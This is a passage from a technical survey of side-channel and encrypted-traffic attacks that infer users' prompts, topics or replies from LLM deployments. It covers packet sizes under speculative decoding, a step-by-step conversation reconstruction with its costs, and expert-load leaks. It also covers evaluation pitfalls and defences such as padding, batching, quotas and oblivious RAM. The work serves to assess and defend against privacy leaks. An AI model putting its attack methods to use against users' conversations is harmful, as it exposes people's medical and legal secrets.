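The temperature $T$ controls how random the choice of each word is. Suppose a reply contains 20 points at which two words are plausible and the better one scores 2 higher. At a temperature of 0.3, the model picks the better word 99.9% of the time, and two replies to the same prompt agree at all 20 points 95% of the time. At a temperature of 1.0, it picks the better word 88% of the time, and the two replies agree at all 20 points less than 1% of the time. In practice the replies would differ even more, because each word influences the ones that follow.

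The attacker can record many replies to each prompt and learn how much they vary, but the victim receives only one randomly sampled reply. The more the replies to a prompt vary, the more the traces of different prompts overlap.

Wei, Abdulrazzag and colleagues (2024), in *When Speculation Spills Secrets*, measured this effect on models that use speculative decoding. When the large model accepts the drafted tokens, several arrive in one packet, but when it rejects them, only one does, so packet sizes show how predictable each part of the reply was. They chose 50 medical questions, recorded up to 30 replies to each, and trained a random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees. They tested it on five new replies per question, where random guessing would pick the right question 2% of the time.

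| Method | Where the draft comes from | Temperature 0.3 | Temperature 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| REST | A store of 120,000 past conversations | 100% | 99.6% |
| BiLD | A smaller model | 95.2% | 63.6% |
| LADE | Word sequences from the model's own output | 91.6% | 61.2% |
| EAGLE | The model's own internal features | 77.6% | 24.0% |

The higher temperature hardly reduced the attack's accuracy against REST. Wei and colleagues attribute this to REST's stable pattern of correct drafts, which come from a fixed store. Against EAGLE, accuracy fell by more than two thirds but was still 12 times the chance level. All the models were small, with at most 8 billion parameters, and the attacker knew the complete list of possible questions.

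Randomness matters less when the attacker wants only the topic. McDonald and Bar Or collected their main results at a temperature of 1.0. They varied GPT-4o's temperature from 0 to 1 and found no significant difference between the lower and upper parts of the range. Their classifier had to recognise replies to 80 different wordings, so it probably couldn't depend on the details of any one reply.

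A change of temperature can also make an attack less accurate simply because the profile no longer matches the traffic. Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, trained a classifier to recognise which of ten models was replying. Its accuracy was 93.2% at the temperature used for training, but 75.0% at 0.3, 88.8% at 0.5 and 80.0% at 1.5. If only the amount of randomness mattered, accuracy should have been higher at 0.3, where replies are less random, than at 0.5.

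### New wording and new subjects

Wei and colleagues kept the profile they had built from 50 questions and tested it on versions of those questions rephrased by ChatGPT. Accuracy was up to 40% for REST, 20% for BiLD and 18.8% for LADE, far below the results for identical questions but well above the 2% expected from random guessing. A higher temperature moderately improved the attack in this test. At low temperatures, the profiling replies to each question were so alike that the classifier learned details that did not carry over to the new wording.

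In a further test, the profile contained 50 questions about common diseases that GPT-4o had suggested, and the victim asked the original 50. A guess now counted as correct if another language model judged that the guessed disease shared symptoms with the real one. REST was correct 35% to 36% of the time and the other two methods 23% to 25%, compared with 6% for random guesses from the list. The two lists overlapped, since both included "What are the symptoms of Common cold?" and covered stroke and depression.

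The benchmark by Pouryousef and colleagues separates training and test prompts more strictly. It contains 60 prompts in six categories, including code generation, mathematics and summarisation, and each of ten models answered every prompt 100 times. For each model, the researchers trained a classifier on 48 prompts and tested it on the other 12. Using only the reply's packets, it identified the category 67.4% of the time on average, against 16.7% by chance. (The abstract gives 76.7%, which does not appear in the detailed results.)

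They left out the request packets because prompt lengths differed so much between categories that the classifier could identify the category from the request alone 51.7% of the time. An assessor who doesn't match prompt lengths could mistake this for leakage of meaning. Code generation and mathematics were the hardest categories to tell apart, since both tend to produce long, structured answers at a similar pace.

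The 67.4% is a rough estimate of how well the attack would work on prompts in general, because there were only ten prompts per category. A prompt's category is also much less private than an illness. Despite the word "Cloud" in the benchmark's full title, the ten models were openly available and ran on the researchers' own server, where no other customers competed for capacity.

### From the topic to the conversation

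Zhang and colleagues attacked six deployments, including DeepSeek's web chatbot, the DeepSeek and GPT-4o APIs, and a chatbot they built on GPT. They collected about 5,000 to 10,000 recordings per deployment and trained a classifier to choose among ten medical or ten legal topics.

| Deployment | Medical topics | Legal topics |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek web chatbot | 98.2% | 92.9% |
| DeepSeek API | 93.7% | 88.7% |
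| Chatbot built on GPT | 92.0% | 89.2% |
| GPT-4o API | 73.0% | 80.7% |

The APIs put several tokens in each packet, so the attacker learned only their combined length. This explains why accuracy was lower for both APIs than for the corresponding chatbots.

The researchers then reconstructed whole conversations. For each victim, they searched their recordings for those most similar to the victim's traffic and gave the matching texts to a local language model as examples. They made the model write a reply whose tokens had the observed lengths, and a second model guessed the user's prompt from this reply. They sent the guess to the real service, compared the new packets with the victim's, and repeated the process up to three times.

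Zhang and colleagues report an average success rate of 95%, counting a reconstruction as successful if it is at least 50% similar to the victim's prompt. For the medical prompts, the high rate mostly reflects how alike the prompts were. They came from structured patient records, and the examples retrieved at the start already had an average semantic similarity of 0.943 to the victim's prompt. After the full attack the figure was between 0.937 and 0.962, so the reconstruction added almost nothing. The legal prompts, which were separate contract clauses, are a better test. Their similarity rose from 0.470 to between 0.540 and 0.580, only just above the threshold for success.

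An attacker could learn much more from the packets about the legal replies. Similarity, measured by the number of characters one would have to change, rose from 0.416 to 0.896 for DeepSeek's chatbot, but only to 0.493 for the GPT-4o API. As in the attacks on processor caches, an attacker recovers the model's words much more accurately than the user's.

Collecting the data for the profile from the commercial services cost about $40, and the attack on 1,200 conversations took another $15 in fees and about 150 hours of GPU time. An enlarged profile with 100 legal topics, ten times as many as before, and 80,000 recordings cost $1,000. The classifier was still right 92% of the time for the GPT-based chatbot and 80% for the API. Reconstructions were worse for the 5% of conversations least similar to anything in the profile, though still better than the retrieved examples.

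### Other models, networks and dates

Researchers trained a new classifier for each service, so it is mostly unknown whether a profile of one model works on another. Pouryousef and colleagues provide some indirect evidence. Their classifier compared two models built on the same base, Qwen3-14B, one of which had extra training in science. It correctly attributed 100% of one model's recordings and 96.7% of the other's. The extra training therefore changed the traffic detectably, but this doesn't show how much less accurate it would make a profile of prompts.

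They also tested whether the classifier still worked when groups of AI agents, working together on ten kinds of task, were organised differently in training and testing. When the organisation was the same, the classifier identified the task 83.0% of the time, compared with 10% by chance. Accuracy fell to 52.0% when it was trained on agents that all communicated directly and tested on agents that reported to a central planner, or the reverse.

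Network conditions affect timing far more than packet sizes. Wei and colleagues ran their EAGLE test on a cloud server more than 1,500 miles from the user. At a temperature of 0.3, the attack identified 77.6% of questions from packet sizes and 14.4% from arrival times. When they simulated a heavily loaded server, accuracy with arrival times fell to 6.4%, while packet sizes worked as well as before. Zhang and colleagues simulated lost and reordered packets, applying both at the same rate. Even at a rate of 10%, the attack on DeepSeek's chatbot lost little accuracy. On the GPT-based chatbot, however, accuracy for medical topics fell from about 94% at a rate of 1% to 16% at a rate of 10%.

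McDonald and Bar Or, Zhang and colleagues, Wei and colleagues, and Pouryousef and colleagues report no test with a profile from another date or another network location. An attacker might build the profile over a home connection and then eavesdrop on an office network, or use a profile that is several months old. McDonald and Bar Or sent all their questions in random order during the same collection, which stopped the classifier from using gradual changes in the service but also means that their results describe a fresh profile. Providers update their models and software often, so the lack of such tests leaves a serious gap in what is known about how long a profile stays useful.

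### Padding, batching and dummy packets

A provider can pad each packet with meaningless data to hide its size, send several tokens together (batching), or mix in dummy packets. Wei and colleagues tested padding and batching at a temperature of 0.8.

| Defence | LADE | REST | BiLD | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.6% | 100% | 49.2% | None |
| Up to 48 random bytes per packet | 3.6% | 27.2% | 4.8% | 5 to 8 times as much data |
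| Tokens from 20 steps sent together | 9.2% | 52% | 11.2% | Longer waits between pieces of text |
| Every packet padded to 1,024 bytes | 3.2% | 2% | 2% | 230 times as much data |

The data overhead figures count only the text, not the rest of each packet. Constant padding reduced the attack to roughly chance level, but this attack used only packet sizes, and padding doesn't change when packets arrive.

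Random padding is weaker because its effect averages out. A random number of bytes between 0 and 48 has a standard deviation of about 14 bytes, which is more than enough to hide the length of one token. But the average padding over $n$ packets has a standard deviation of $14/\sqrt{n}$, or about 1 byte for a reply of 200 packets, so an eavesdropper can still estimate the total amount of text well.

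McDonald and Bar Or tested random padding on GPT-4o mini as Microsoft deployed it, and the AUPRC fell from 97.5% to 92.9%. The drop is small, but they judge that the attack is probably no longer practical at this level. This is consistent with their main results, where the same model had a similar AUPRC and a projected precision of only 1.5% at 20% recall.

In simulations on OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, sending five tokens at a time reduced the attack's score from 98.2% to 94.8%, and adding dummy packets reduced it from 98.1% to 93.3%. Batching worked much better for most of the other models tested, and the researchers could not explain why GPT-4o mini was an exception. Dummy packets also helped more on other models, reducing the score for Grok 3 mini from 90.0% to 72.1% when the attack used only packet sizes. They increased traffic to two to three times its original volume.

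Zhang and colleagues inserted dummy packets, which were copies of real packets, at random positions. Adding 20% more packets usually made little difference. Adding as many dummy packets as real ones cut the attack's accuracy on the DeepSeek API to 12–15%, near the 10% chance level, but left it at 33–39% on the GPT-based chatbot.

Padding can also fail to hide the number of tokens per step. Using only this information, Zhang and colleagues identified 73% of medical topics on DeepSeek's services, which produce a varying number of tokens at each step. On GPT-4o, they did no better than guessing.

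Cloudflare introduced random padding in 2024 in response to the token-length attack. After McDonald and Bar Or notified the providers in June 2025, OpenAI and xAI addressed the problem in August, Mistral in September and Microsoft in October. Other providers declined or did not reply. All the Whisper Leak results in the earlier table predate these fixes. *Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis* (2025) also describes batching and padding as measures that major providers had already adopted. Zhang and colleagues report that the providers' own chatbots for GPT, Claude and Gemini combined both, so an eavesdropper saw only a few packets of several thousand bytes. The researchers did not attack these chatbots, so the high success rates they report don't apply to them.

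A provider's padding protects only the connection it controls. Many companies build a chatbot on someone else's model, and their server receives the padded packets, removes the padding and streams the text to the user one token at a time. Zhang and colleagues found that common software for such chatbots did not add padding. Their GPT-based chatbot leaked more than the GPT-4o API behind it because its server split the provider's batches back into single tokens. An assessor therefore has to record the packets that reach the user's device, whatever protection the model's provider has announced.

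## How to judge a reported success rate

The success rate of a profiling attack depends on the test as well as on the leak. In *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security*, Arp, Quiring and colleagues (2020) checked 30 papers from leading security conferences for ten common errors and found at least three in each. *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026) lists the ten errors, which include ignoring how rare the target is and testing only in a laboratory. Most can affect profiling attacks too. A reader can catch them by asking where the test traces came from and what else could have produced the score.

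### Did the training and test traces come from one capture?

A chip's temperature, the other programs running on the machine and the network load all change from hour to hour. If a researcher records every prompt about asthma in the morning and every prompt about diabetes in the afternoon, a classifier can tell the illnesses apart by the time of day. Suppose 64 independent readings each shift by half a standard deviation between the two sessions. The best classifier would be right 97.7% of the time, by the error formula from the first section, even if the text had no effect on the trace.

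Arp and colleagues call this a spurious correlation and found it in 20% of the papers. Recording the prompts in random order prevents it. An assessor can also record one fixed prompt in both sessions and train a classifier to tell the sessions apart. If the classifier succeeds, the traces differ by session even when the prompt is the same.

Test data can also influence an attack before the final test, a problem Arp and colleagues call data snooping. For example, a researcher might use all the traces to pick the most informative readings, and only then set some traces aside for testing. A data set might contain 200 prompts, half about each of two illnesses, with 1,664 independent load values per prompt that are unrelated to the illness. By chance alone, the 20 values that differ most between the groups will differ by about 0.4 standard deviations each. A classifier using those 20 values would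 be right about 80% of the time on prompts held out from the same 200, but only 50% of the time on new ones. Using the test data to remove outliers or tune an alarm threshold can inflate a score in the same way.

### Did they share templates or near-duplicates?

A random split can put traces of the same text in both the training and test sets. Alhalawani and colleagues recorded their 50 words with a single prompt, so each test trace had about 1,690 training traces of the same text. Their 97.2% accuracy shows that the emissions are repeatable from one run to the next, but it does not show that the classifier works on other wording.

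Repeated recordings also make a result look more certain than it is. If a test has $n$ traces, with $m$ from each prompt, and the results for one prompt have a correlation of $\rho$, the test is worth about

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

independent traces. For 20 prompts recorded 100 times each and $\rho = 0.2$, the 2,000 traces are worth about 96. The margin of error on a 90% success rate is then about 6 percentage points instead of 1.3.

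A researcher who wants to test an attack on new text should put all the recordings of a prompt on the same side of the split between training and test data. The same applies to all prompts made from one template and all parts of one conversation.

### Did every test input belong to a profiled class?

A closed-set test includes only inputs that belong to one of the classes the classifier was trained on, so the classifier never has to recognise that an input is irrelevant. Suppose that only one in ten messages to a medical chatbot mentions any of the 116 illnesses that Ding and colleagues profiled. Their classifier would name an illness for every message, so even if it were right about 99.8% of the messages that mention a profiled illness, about 90% of its answers would be wrong. Its closed-set accuracy would still be 99.8%, because that test leaves out the other messages.

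### Did anyone measure a victim?

A success rate based on footprints recorded in software shows what an attacker could achieve with a perfect side channel. The 91.2% token recovery that Nuriyev and Kulp achieved is one such figure, as are most of the accuracies in *MoEcho*. These are not the results of complete attacks, because the footprints were not measured through a side channel.

The 99.8% success rate for illnesses in *MoEcho* comes from measured traces. Ding and colleagues describe two kinds of attacker, malware on the victim's machine and another customer running a separate virtual machine on the same cloud server, but they took their measurements on a single workstation.

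Researchers sometimes also take measurements with help that an attacker wouldn't have. Alhalawani and colleagues, for example, used a hardware signal to find the start of each calculation, so their reported accuracy doesn't reflect the errors an attacker would make in finding it.

### Rare secrets and false alarms

When an attacker screens many people for one sensitive subject, the share of alarms that are correct depends partly on the base rate, which is how common the subject is. Suppose one conversation in 10,000 is sensitive, and a classifier flags 95% of the sensitive conversations and wrongly flags 1% of the others. In a million conversations, it flags 95 of the 100 sensitive ones and 9,999 of the 999,900 others. Only 95 of its 10,094 alarms, or 0.94%, are correct.

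In general, let $\pi$ be the share of conversations that are sensitive, $r$ the detection rate and $f$ the false-alarm rate. The precision is then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi r}{\pi r + (1-\pi) f}.$$

An alarm has even odds of being right when true and false alarms are equally common. Setting $\pi r = (1-\pi) f$ gives

$$f = \frac{\pi r}{1-\pi}.$$

In the example, this is 0.0095%, or about one false alarm in 10,500 ordinary conversations. The table shows how both results change with the base rate at a 95% detection rate.

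| Sensitive conversations | Precision with 1% false alarms | False-alarm rate for even odds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 91.3% | 10.6% |
| 1 in 100 | 49.0% | 0.96% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 8.7% | 0.095% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.94% | 0.0095% |

Accuracy can be high even when most alarms are false. The classifier in the example classifies 99% of all conversations correctly, but a program that never raised an alarm would classify 99.99% correctly. Arp and colleagues give a similar warning about the ROC curve, which plots detection rate against false-alarm rate. In their example, with one target for every 100 other cases, the curve looks excellent although the precision is low.

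Only a large test can show that a false-alarm rate is low enough. If the true rate is $f$, the chance of seeing no false alarm in $n$ ordinary conversations is about $e^{-nf}$, which falls below 5% once $nf$ reaches 3. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.0095%, a researcher needs about 32,000 ordinary conversations without a false alarm. McDonald and Bar Or's projections for rare topics are based on far fewer conversations.

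The base rate protects people less if an attacker already suspects them, as the first row of the table shows. Repetition also helps the attacker, because each alarm multiplies the odds that a person has the secret by $r/f$, which is 95 here. Suppose that one person in 10,000 has the secret and mentions it in every conversation. The chance that a given person has it is still under 1% after one alarm, but it rises to 47% after alarms in two out of two conversations and 99% after three out of three. These figures assume that errors are independent, which may not hold for someone who often writes about a similar but harmless subject and could trigger repeated false alarms.

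### The dispute over website fingerprinting

Researchers had already argued about these problems in work on website fingerprinting, in which an eavesdropper profiles the encrypted traffic of known web pages to recognise which one someone else is loading. The dispute was about attacks on users of Tor, a network that relays traffic through several computers to hide who is visiting which site. By 2013, the best attacks identified more than 90% of visits to a set of 100 pages.

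The Tor Project's *A Critique of Website Traffic Fingerprinting Attacks* distinguished closed-set tests ("closed world" in this field) from open-world tests, in which people can also visit pages outside the set. *A Critical Evaluation of Website Fingerprinting Attacks* (Juarez, Afroz and colleagues, 2014) then listed the assumptions behind the published success rates. The attacker had to use the same software and network connection as the victim, and visit the same pages at nearly the same time. The attacker also had to know where each page load began and ended, and no other traffic could be mixed in.

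They changed one condition at a time, using the 100 most popular sites and a classifier from earlier work.

| Condition changed | Matched accuracy | Accuracy after the change |
|---|---|---|
| A second page starts loading half a second later | 77.1% | 9.8% |
| Browser version 3.5 in training, 2.4.7 in the attack | 76.4% | 16.3% |
| Browser version 3.5 in training, 3.5.2.1 in the attack | 76.4% | 72.4% |
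| Profile from Leuven, attack in New York | 67.0% | 8.8% |
| Profile from Singapore, attack in New York | 76.4% | 68.5% |

A mismatch is therefore not always serious. Juarez and colleagues attribute the difference to the fact that the machines in Singapore and New York were in the same company's data centres, while the one in Leuven was on a university network. A profile's accuracy also declined over time, falling below 50% in less than ten days because the pages changed.

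For the base rate, Juarez and colleagues monitored four popular pages in an open-world test with about 35,000 others. The classifier detected 80% of visits to the four pages and raised false alarms for 2.6% of the rest. If people visited 30,000 pages equally often, only 0.4% of the alarms would be right. In browsing records from 80 paid volunteers, the four home pages made up 3.5% of visits, which raises the figure to 53%. For less popular pages with a 0.5% share, the same rates give about 13%. (The paper prints 0.13%, which doesn't fit its own numbers.)

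Juarez and colleagues also took 100 web addresses from each of three volunteers' records and tried to identify the pages using a profile of the 100 most popular sites. Between 86% and 99% of the guesses were wrong. The classifier could not label a page "unknown", and many of the pages were deeper within a site than the home pages it was trained on.

The researchers tried to reduce false alarms by rejecting guesses with a low estimated probability. In the largest open-world test, this cut false alarms from 647 to 235 without lowering the detection rate. In a setting with exceptionally many false alarms, it doubled precision, but so many false alarms remained that precision was still very low. The researchers concluded that rejecting these guesses only partly solves the problem.

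Wang (2018), in *Optimizing Precision for Open-World Website Fingerprinting*, accepted that earlier attacks had failed in large open-world tests but attributed this to their design. Researchers had built them to catch as many visits as possible, whereas Wang argued that precision matters more. If one conversation in 10,000 is sensitive, a classifier that detects only 20% of the sensitive conversations but falsely flags just one in 100,000 of the others has a precision of 67%. It misses most targets, but an attacker who needs only a few reliable identifications may accept that. Low precision at one threshold therefore doesn't prove that an attack is useless at every threshold.

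### Plausible output that the trace did not contain

Attacks that reconstruct text or images can also score well for a reason that has little to do with the trace. Let $z$ be the trace and $x$ a possible text. A decoder that looks for the most probable text chooses

$$\hat{x} = \underset{x}{\arg\max}\; P(z \mid x)\, P(x).$$

The first factor measures how well the text fits the trace, and the second measures how common such text is. If many texts fit equally well, the second factor determines the output, which is then the most common of them. This is why Jo and colleagues' attack put the wrong year in a date, 2001 instead of 1984.

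Information theory sets a limit on what a better decoder can do. If $X$ is the victim's text, $Z$ the trace and $\hat{X}$ the reconstruction, then

$$I(X;\hat{X}) \le I(X;Z),$$

where $I$ is the mutual information, the average number of bits that one quantity reveals about another. A stronger language model can make fuller use of the trace and remove impossible words, but it can't add facts about this particular victim that the trace lacked. Fluent output is therefore no evidence of a large leak.

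The same effect can be easier to see with images. *ML-Assisted Power Side-Channel Attacks on ML Accelerators in Shared FPGAs* (2026) describes six attacks that reconstruct a victim's input image from power measurements. In four, the attacker recovers only a greyscale picture, and a trained model adds the colours. This model was the main source of error. It can colour grass convincingly because grass is usually green, but it would have to guess the colour of a car. In the other two, the attacker measures each colour channel separately, which improved the pictures more than anything else.

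*Automated Side Channel Analysis of Media Software with Manifold Learning* (Yuan, Pang and Wang, 2021) uses a more general design, an autoencoder that learns to turn a trace of cache or memory activity directly into an image, a sound or a text. Such a network, if trained only on portraits, will tend to produce a face from any trace, so its output will usually match the original in having two eyes, a nose and a mouth in the right places. *CacheQL* (2022) uses a stricter measure, the share of reconstructed portraits that count as the same face as the original.

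*R+R: Demystifying ML-Assisted Side-Channel Analysis Framework*, a paper from the 2024 security conference ACSAC, examines machine-learning frameworks for side-channel analysis, using image reconstruction as a case study. Its data and code are public as *ACSAC_ML_SCA_EVA Artifacts* (2024), so other researchers can inspect its evaluation and try further controls. ACSAC reports that reviewers examined the paper's materials, but does not list its results as independently reproduced.

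### Shuffled traces and guesses without a trace

An assessor can measure how much of a score comes from the trace by training the attack normally, then shuffling the test traces so that each is paired with a different text. Any remaining score comes from the similarity of the texts to one another and from the decoder's training. The assessor could instead use random numbers with the same average and spread as real traces, but shuffled traces are a fairer comparison because a decoder may behave strangely on input unlike any real trace.

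Another control is to guess from prior knowledge alone, without the trace. For a classifier, this means always naming the most common class. For a text, the assessor can have a language model write a typical reply to a medical question and score it as if it were a reconstruction. Arp and colleagues advise researchers to compare complex methods with simple ones, and guessing without the trace is the simplest alternative to a profiling attack. Gao and colleagues ran a partial version of this control by reconstructing prompts from the replies alone, and nearly all of the prompts still counted as leaked.

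Suppose that 60% of reconstructions pass a similarity threshold with the right traces and 35% with shuffled ones. If $s$ is the first rate and $c$ the second, and a text that the trace doesn't help to recover still passes at the rate $c$, the share that the trace did help to recover is

$$\frac{s-c}{1-c} = \frac{0.60-0.35}{0.65} \approx 38\%.$$

The assessor can check the procedure by randomly shuffling the illness labels among the prompts before training, then repeating every step, including the choice of readings. A sound procedure should now do no better than chance. The researcher who picked 20 of 1,664 readings using all the data would still get about 80%, which exposes the mistake. This check doesn't detect an effect of the recording session, because the shuffle also breaks the link between illness and session. To detect that, the assessor needs recordings of the fixed prompt from both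 sessions.

### What a test under ideal conditions establishes

High accuracy under ideal conditions still proves that a leak exists if the score remains high with the controls in place. Spurious correlations, data snooping and a decoder that writes typical text can each produce a high score even when the trace reveals nothing. A closed-set test or a perfectly matched profile limits only how widely the result applies, because the classifier still has to get its information from the trace. Footprints recorded in software prove that the model's execution depends on the text, but they don't prove that an outsider can observe this.

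A developer may decide to change the code just because a leak exists. *CacheQL* measures leaks and locates them in a program, and its developers describe it as a bug detector, not a tool for real attacks. Evaluators of cryptographic chips likewise often assume an attacker with unlimited power, to find the worst case. In *Profiled Side-channel Analysis in the Efficient Attacker Framework*, Picek, Heuser and colleagues instead look for the least power an attacker needs to succeed. An operator deciding how urgent a leak is also needs to know this minimum.

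A low success rate is also a poor reason to ignore a leak, since attacks improve. In 2009, an attack on Tor correctly identified which of 775 pages a user was visiting 3% of the time. Two years later, another attack reached 54.6% on the same data. Juarez and colleagues themselves do not dismiss website fingerprinting as a threat. They expect it to work best against a page that is unusual and rarely changes, or against a person whose software and habits the attacker already knows.

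### Which mismatches the main studies tested

A dash in the table means that no result in the earlier sections covers that mismatch. The last two rows, on cipher keys and web pages, are there for comparison.

| Study | Text | Unseen secrets | Model or software | Device or network | Time | Background load |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grover and colleagues | — | — | — | — | — | — |
| Ding and colleagues | New template, new subject | — | — | — | — | Other users, footprints only |
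| Nuriyev and Kulp | — | — | — | — | — | — |
| Weiss and colleagues (*Detokenization Leaks*) | — | — | Same running program | Same machine | — | — |
| Alhalawani and colleagues | New phrasing, prompt recovery only | 25 words | — | — | — | — |
| Jo and colleagues | Five text collections | Whole vocabulary | Private adapter | — | — | — |
| Wei and colleagues | Rephrased questions | Other diseases, with some overlap | — | — | — | Simulated |
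| McDonald and Bar Or | New wording | — | — | — | — | — |
| Zhang and colleagues | Conversations unlike the profile | — | — | Simulated packet loss | — | — |
| Pouryousef and colleagues | New prompts | — | Temperature, organisation of agents | — | — | — |
| Danial and colleagues (cipher keys) | Not applicable | Not applicable | — | Ten other chips | — | — |
| Juarez and colleagues (web pages) | Pages from volunteers' records | Pages outside the profile | Browser version | Other cities | Up to 90 days | A second page |

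A dash matters only if the attacker would face that mismatch. Weiss and colleagues assume an attacker who profiles the same running program they later spy on, so the model and device stay the same. For an attacker with a separate copy, the dashes under "Device or network" are a gap. No language-model study in the table has an entry under "Time", although a researcher could test this mismatch by repeating the recordings a week later.

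Even a full row doesn't show what happens when several conditions change together, as they often would for an attacker who knows little about the victim. Juarez and colleagues changed one condition at a time and did not examine combined changes in depth.

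## Defences and how to test them

A profiling attack works only if the model's execution depends on the text, the attacker can measure that execution, and the profile fits the system under attack. A defender can make the execution the same for every text, make the measurement less precise, remove the attacker's access, or make the deployed model run differently from the public copy so that the profile fits poorly. Only the first removes the information. The other three make it harder to obtain, so their value depends on how the attacker responds.

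### Padding the expert load

The earlier ten-token prompts about a cold and about hemophilia had expert loads of (8, 8, 3, 1) and (7, 5, 4, 4), respectively. A server can hide this difference by giving the less busy experts dummy tokens and discarding the results. It can also set a fixed quota for each expert and drop any tokens above it.

| Scheme | Cold | Hemophilia | Tokens processed |
|---|---|---|---|
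| No padding | (8, 8, 3, 1) | (7, 5, 4, 4) | 20 and 20 |
| Pad to the layer's busiest expert | (8, 8, 8, 8) | (7, 7, 7, 7) | 32 and 28 |
| Pad to the length of the prompt | (10, 10, 10, 10) | (10, 10, 10, 10) | 40 and 40 |
| Fixed quota of 5 | (5, 5, 5, 5) | (5, 5, 5, 5) | 20 and 20 |

Padding to the busiest expert still reveals one number per layer, here 8 or 7. Padding to the prompt's length reveals only that length, but every expert now does as much work as if it had processed every token. With $M$ experts, $k$ of them active per token, and $N$ tokens, the work grows by a factor of

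$$\frac{MN}{kN} = \frac{M}{k}.$$

This is 2 in the example, 8 for gpt-oss-20b and 10.7 for DeepSeek-V2 Lite, which cancels the saving of mixture-of-experts models. The quota adds no computation, but it drops six of the 20 expert assignments for the cold prompt and two for the hemophilia prompt, which can make the answer worse.

*CipherGenome* (Yang and Liu, 2026) measured how much padding helps on a model that reads DNA instead of words. The model has 24 layers of 8 experts and uses 2 experts per token. In this design, a laboratory keeps the DNA sequence and the router on its own machine and sends encrypted tokens to rented servers, which run the experts. The encryption hides the tokens, but the machine that distributes the work can still count how many go to each expert. Given these 192 counts for a stretch of 1,024 tokens, a simple classifier identified which of 16 bacterial genomes the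 stretch came from with 54.9% accuracy, compared with 6.25% by chance.

| Padding | Accuracy, 1,024 tokens | Relative cost | Accuracy, 4,096 tokens | Relative cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each expert rounded up to a multiple of 256 | 54.9% | 1.00 | 78.8% | 1.00 |
| All experts padded to the busiest, in steps of 16 | 25.0% | 0.95 | 43.8% | 1.12 |
| All experts padded to the busiest, in steps of 256 | 8.9% | 1.38 | 23.3% | 1.22 |
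| Full padding | 6.25% | 2.71 | not reported | not reported |

Overhead here means the number of token slots sent. The scheme that lowers accuracy to 25.0% sends fewer slots than the baseline, but only because the baseline already contains padding. Full padding should send $M/k = 4$ times as many slots as there are real tokens. It sends 2.71 times as many as the baseline, so the baseline must send about 1.5 times as many as it needs. Compared with no padding, the 25.0% scheme sends about 1.4 times as many slots and the 8.9% scheme about 2.0 times as many.

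Coarser steps protect better because they leave fewer possible values. With 1,024 tokens, the busiest expert in a layer handles between 256 and 1,024 of them, so its count can take 49 values in steps of 16 but only 4 in steps of 256. Longer inputs give the classifier more evidence, so a padding scheme that works on short inputs can fail on long ones. The 8.9% has a 95% confidence interval from 3.6% to 15.2%, which is compatible with pure guessing but also with a small remaining leak.

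These counts came from simulating what the distributing machine would see, not from a side channel. In the working system, padding to the busiest expert raised the time to process 1,024 tokens from 6.85 to 8.23 seconds. The same model took 1.33 seconds without encryption.

### Fixed quotas and dropped tokens

Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *CryptoMoE*, developed the quota approach for a cryptographic system in which the server computes on text it can't read. Every expert processes exactly $t$ tokens in each layer, and they recommend twice the average load:

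$$t = \frac{2Nk}{M}.$$

When more than $t$ tokens go to one expert, the system keeps those with the highest router scores, because the expert contributes most to them. The table shows the average accuracy on eight common-sense reasoning tests and the time per token on a fast local network.

| | DeepSeekMoE | OLMoE | QWenMoE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, original routing | 62.2% | 63.0% | 62.0% |
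| Accuracy, quota with random dropping | 57.9% | 50.9% | 55.1% |
| Accuracy, quota keeping the highest scores | 61.8% | 62.5% | 62.0% |
| Minutes per token, every expert runs | 2.33 | 0.99 | 1.98 |
| Minutes per token, quota | 0.76 | 0.36 | 0.56 |
| Minutes per token, routing revealed | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.64 |

Keeping the highest-scoring tokens preserves 99.2% of the original accuracy on average. The quota system is 2.8 to 3.5 times as fast as running every expert, and about as fast as revealing the routing. But all three versions take minutes because they compute on encrypted data, where equal loads allow a shortcut that unequal loads don't. An ordinary server wouldn't gain from that shortcut, and with a quota of twice the average load, it would do about twice the expert work.

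Zhou and colleagues did not run a side-channel attack on the quota system. Its protection follows from the design, because the load is the same for all texts of equal length. On an ordinary server, this would hold only if the software handled dummy tokens exactly like real ones.

The method works less well on inputs shorter than about 64 tokens, whose loads are very uneven. Another weakness is that when several users share a batch, their tokens compete for places in the quota. Jo and colleagues cite earlier attacks in which one user exploited routing within a batch to drop or steal other users' tokens. A separate quota for each user would avoid the competition, but each user's load would be less even than the batch's.

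Padding to the busiest expert and using a quota both require a lot of extra computation to protect a reply generated for a single user. During decoding, each expert receives either one token or none, so hiding which experts run means running all of them. *SecMoE* (2026) describes a cryptographic alternative that selects an expert's parameters without revealing the choice to the server and then computes only that expert.

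### Hiding which memory the model reads

Equal workloads don't protect steps where software looks up pieces of the text in a table. Oblivious RAM, a cryptographic method for such lookups, keeps moving and re-encrypting the stored data so that any two lookup sequences of the same length look alike to an observer.

*OTRO* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applied oblivious RAM to the step that splits a prompt into tokens, which the attack in *TDXRay* used to read prompts inside confidential virtual machines. A standard form of oblivious RAM made this step 19.3 times slower and tripled the average wait for the first token of the reply. Moving the step to the GPU, where the host can't observe memory accesses, made it 632 times slower.

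Their solution keeps several copies of these tables, each shuffled differently, and reshuffles a used copy while the others answer lookups. This works because the server only reads the tables. The server also splits a long prompt into parts and tokenizes each part while the GPU processes the previous one. For prompts of realistic length on Llama, Qwen and the larger of two Gemma models, the first token arrived as quickly as without protection. The observer still learns the prompt's length.

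Jo and colleagues also suggest oblivious RAM as a defence against their attack on skipped neurons, but warn that it has a high overhead. Lee and colleagues' approach would be hard to extend to neurons or experts because it needs several copies of the protected data, and the neuron and expert weights make up most of the model. A simpler defence is to stop skipping inactive neurons, but this loses a speed-up of up to a factor of two.

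### Blurring the measurement

Ding and colleagues propose running a layer's experts in random order, so that an observer can't tell which expert a measurement belongs to, but they did not test this. In the small example, the observer would still see the four loads and could sort them by size. The sorted loads, (8, 8, 3, 1) and (7, 5, 4, 4), remain easy to tell apart. A random order also doesn't protect against a channel that identifies experts by their place in memory.

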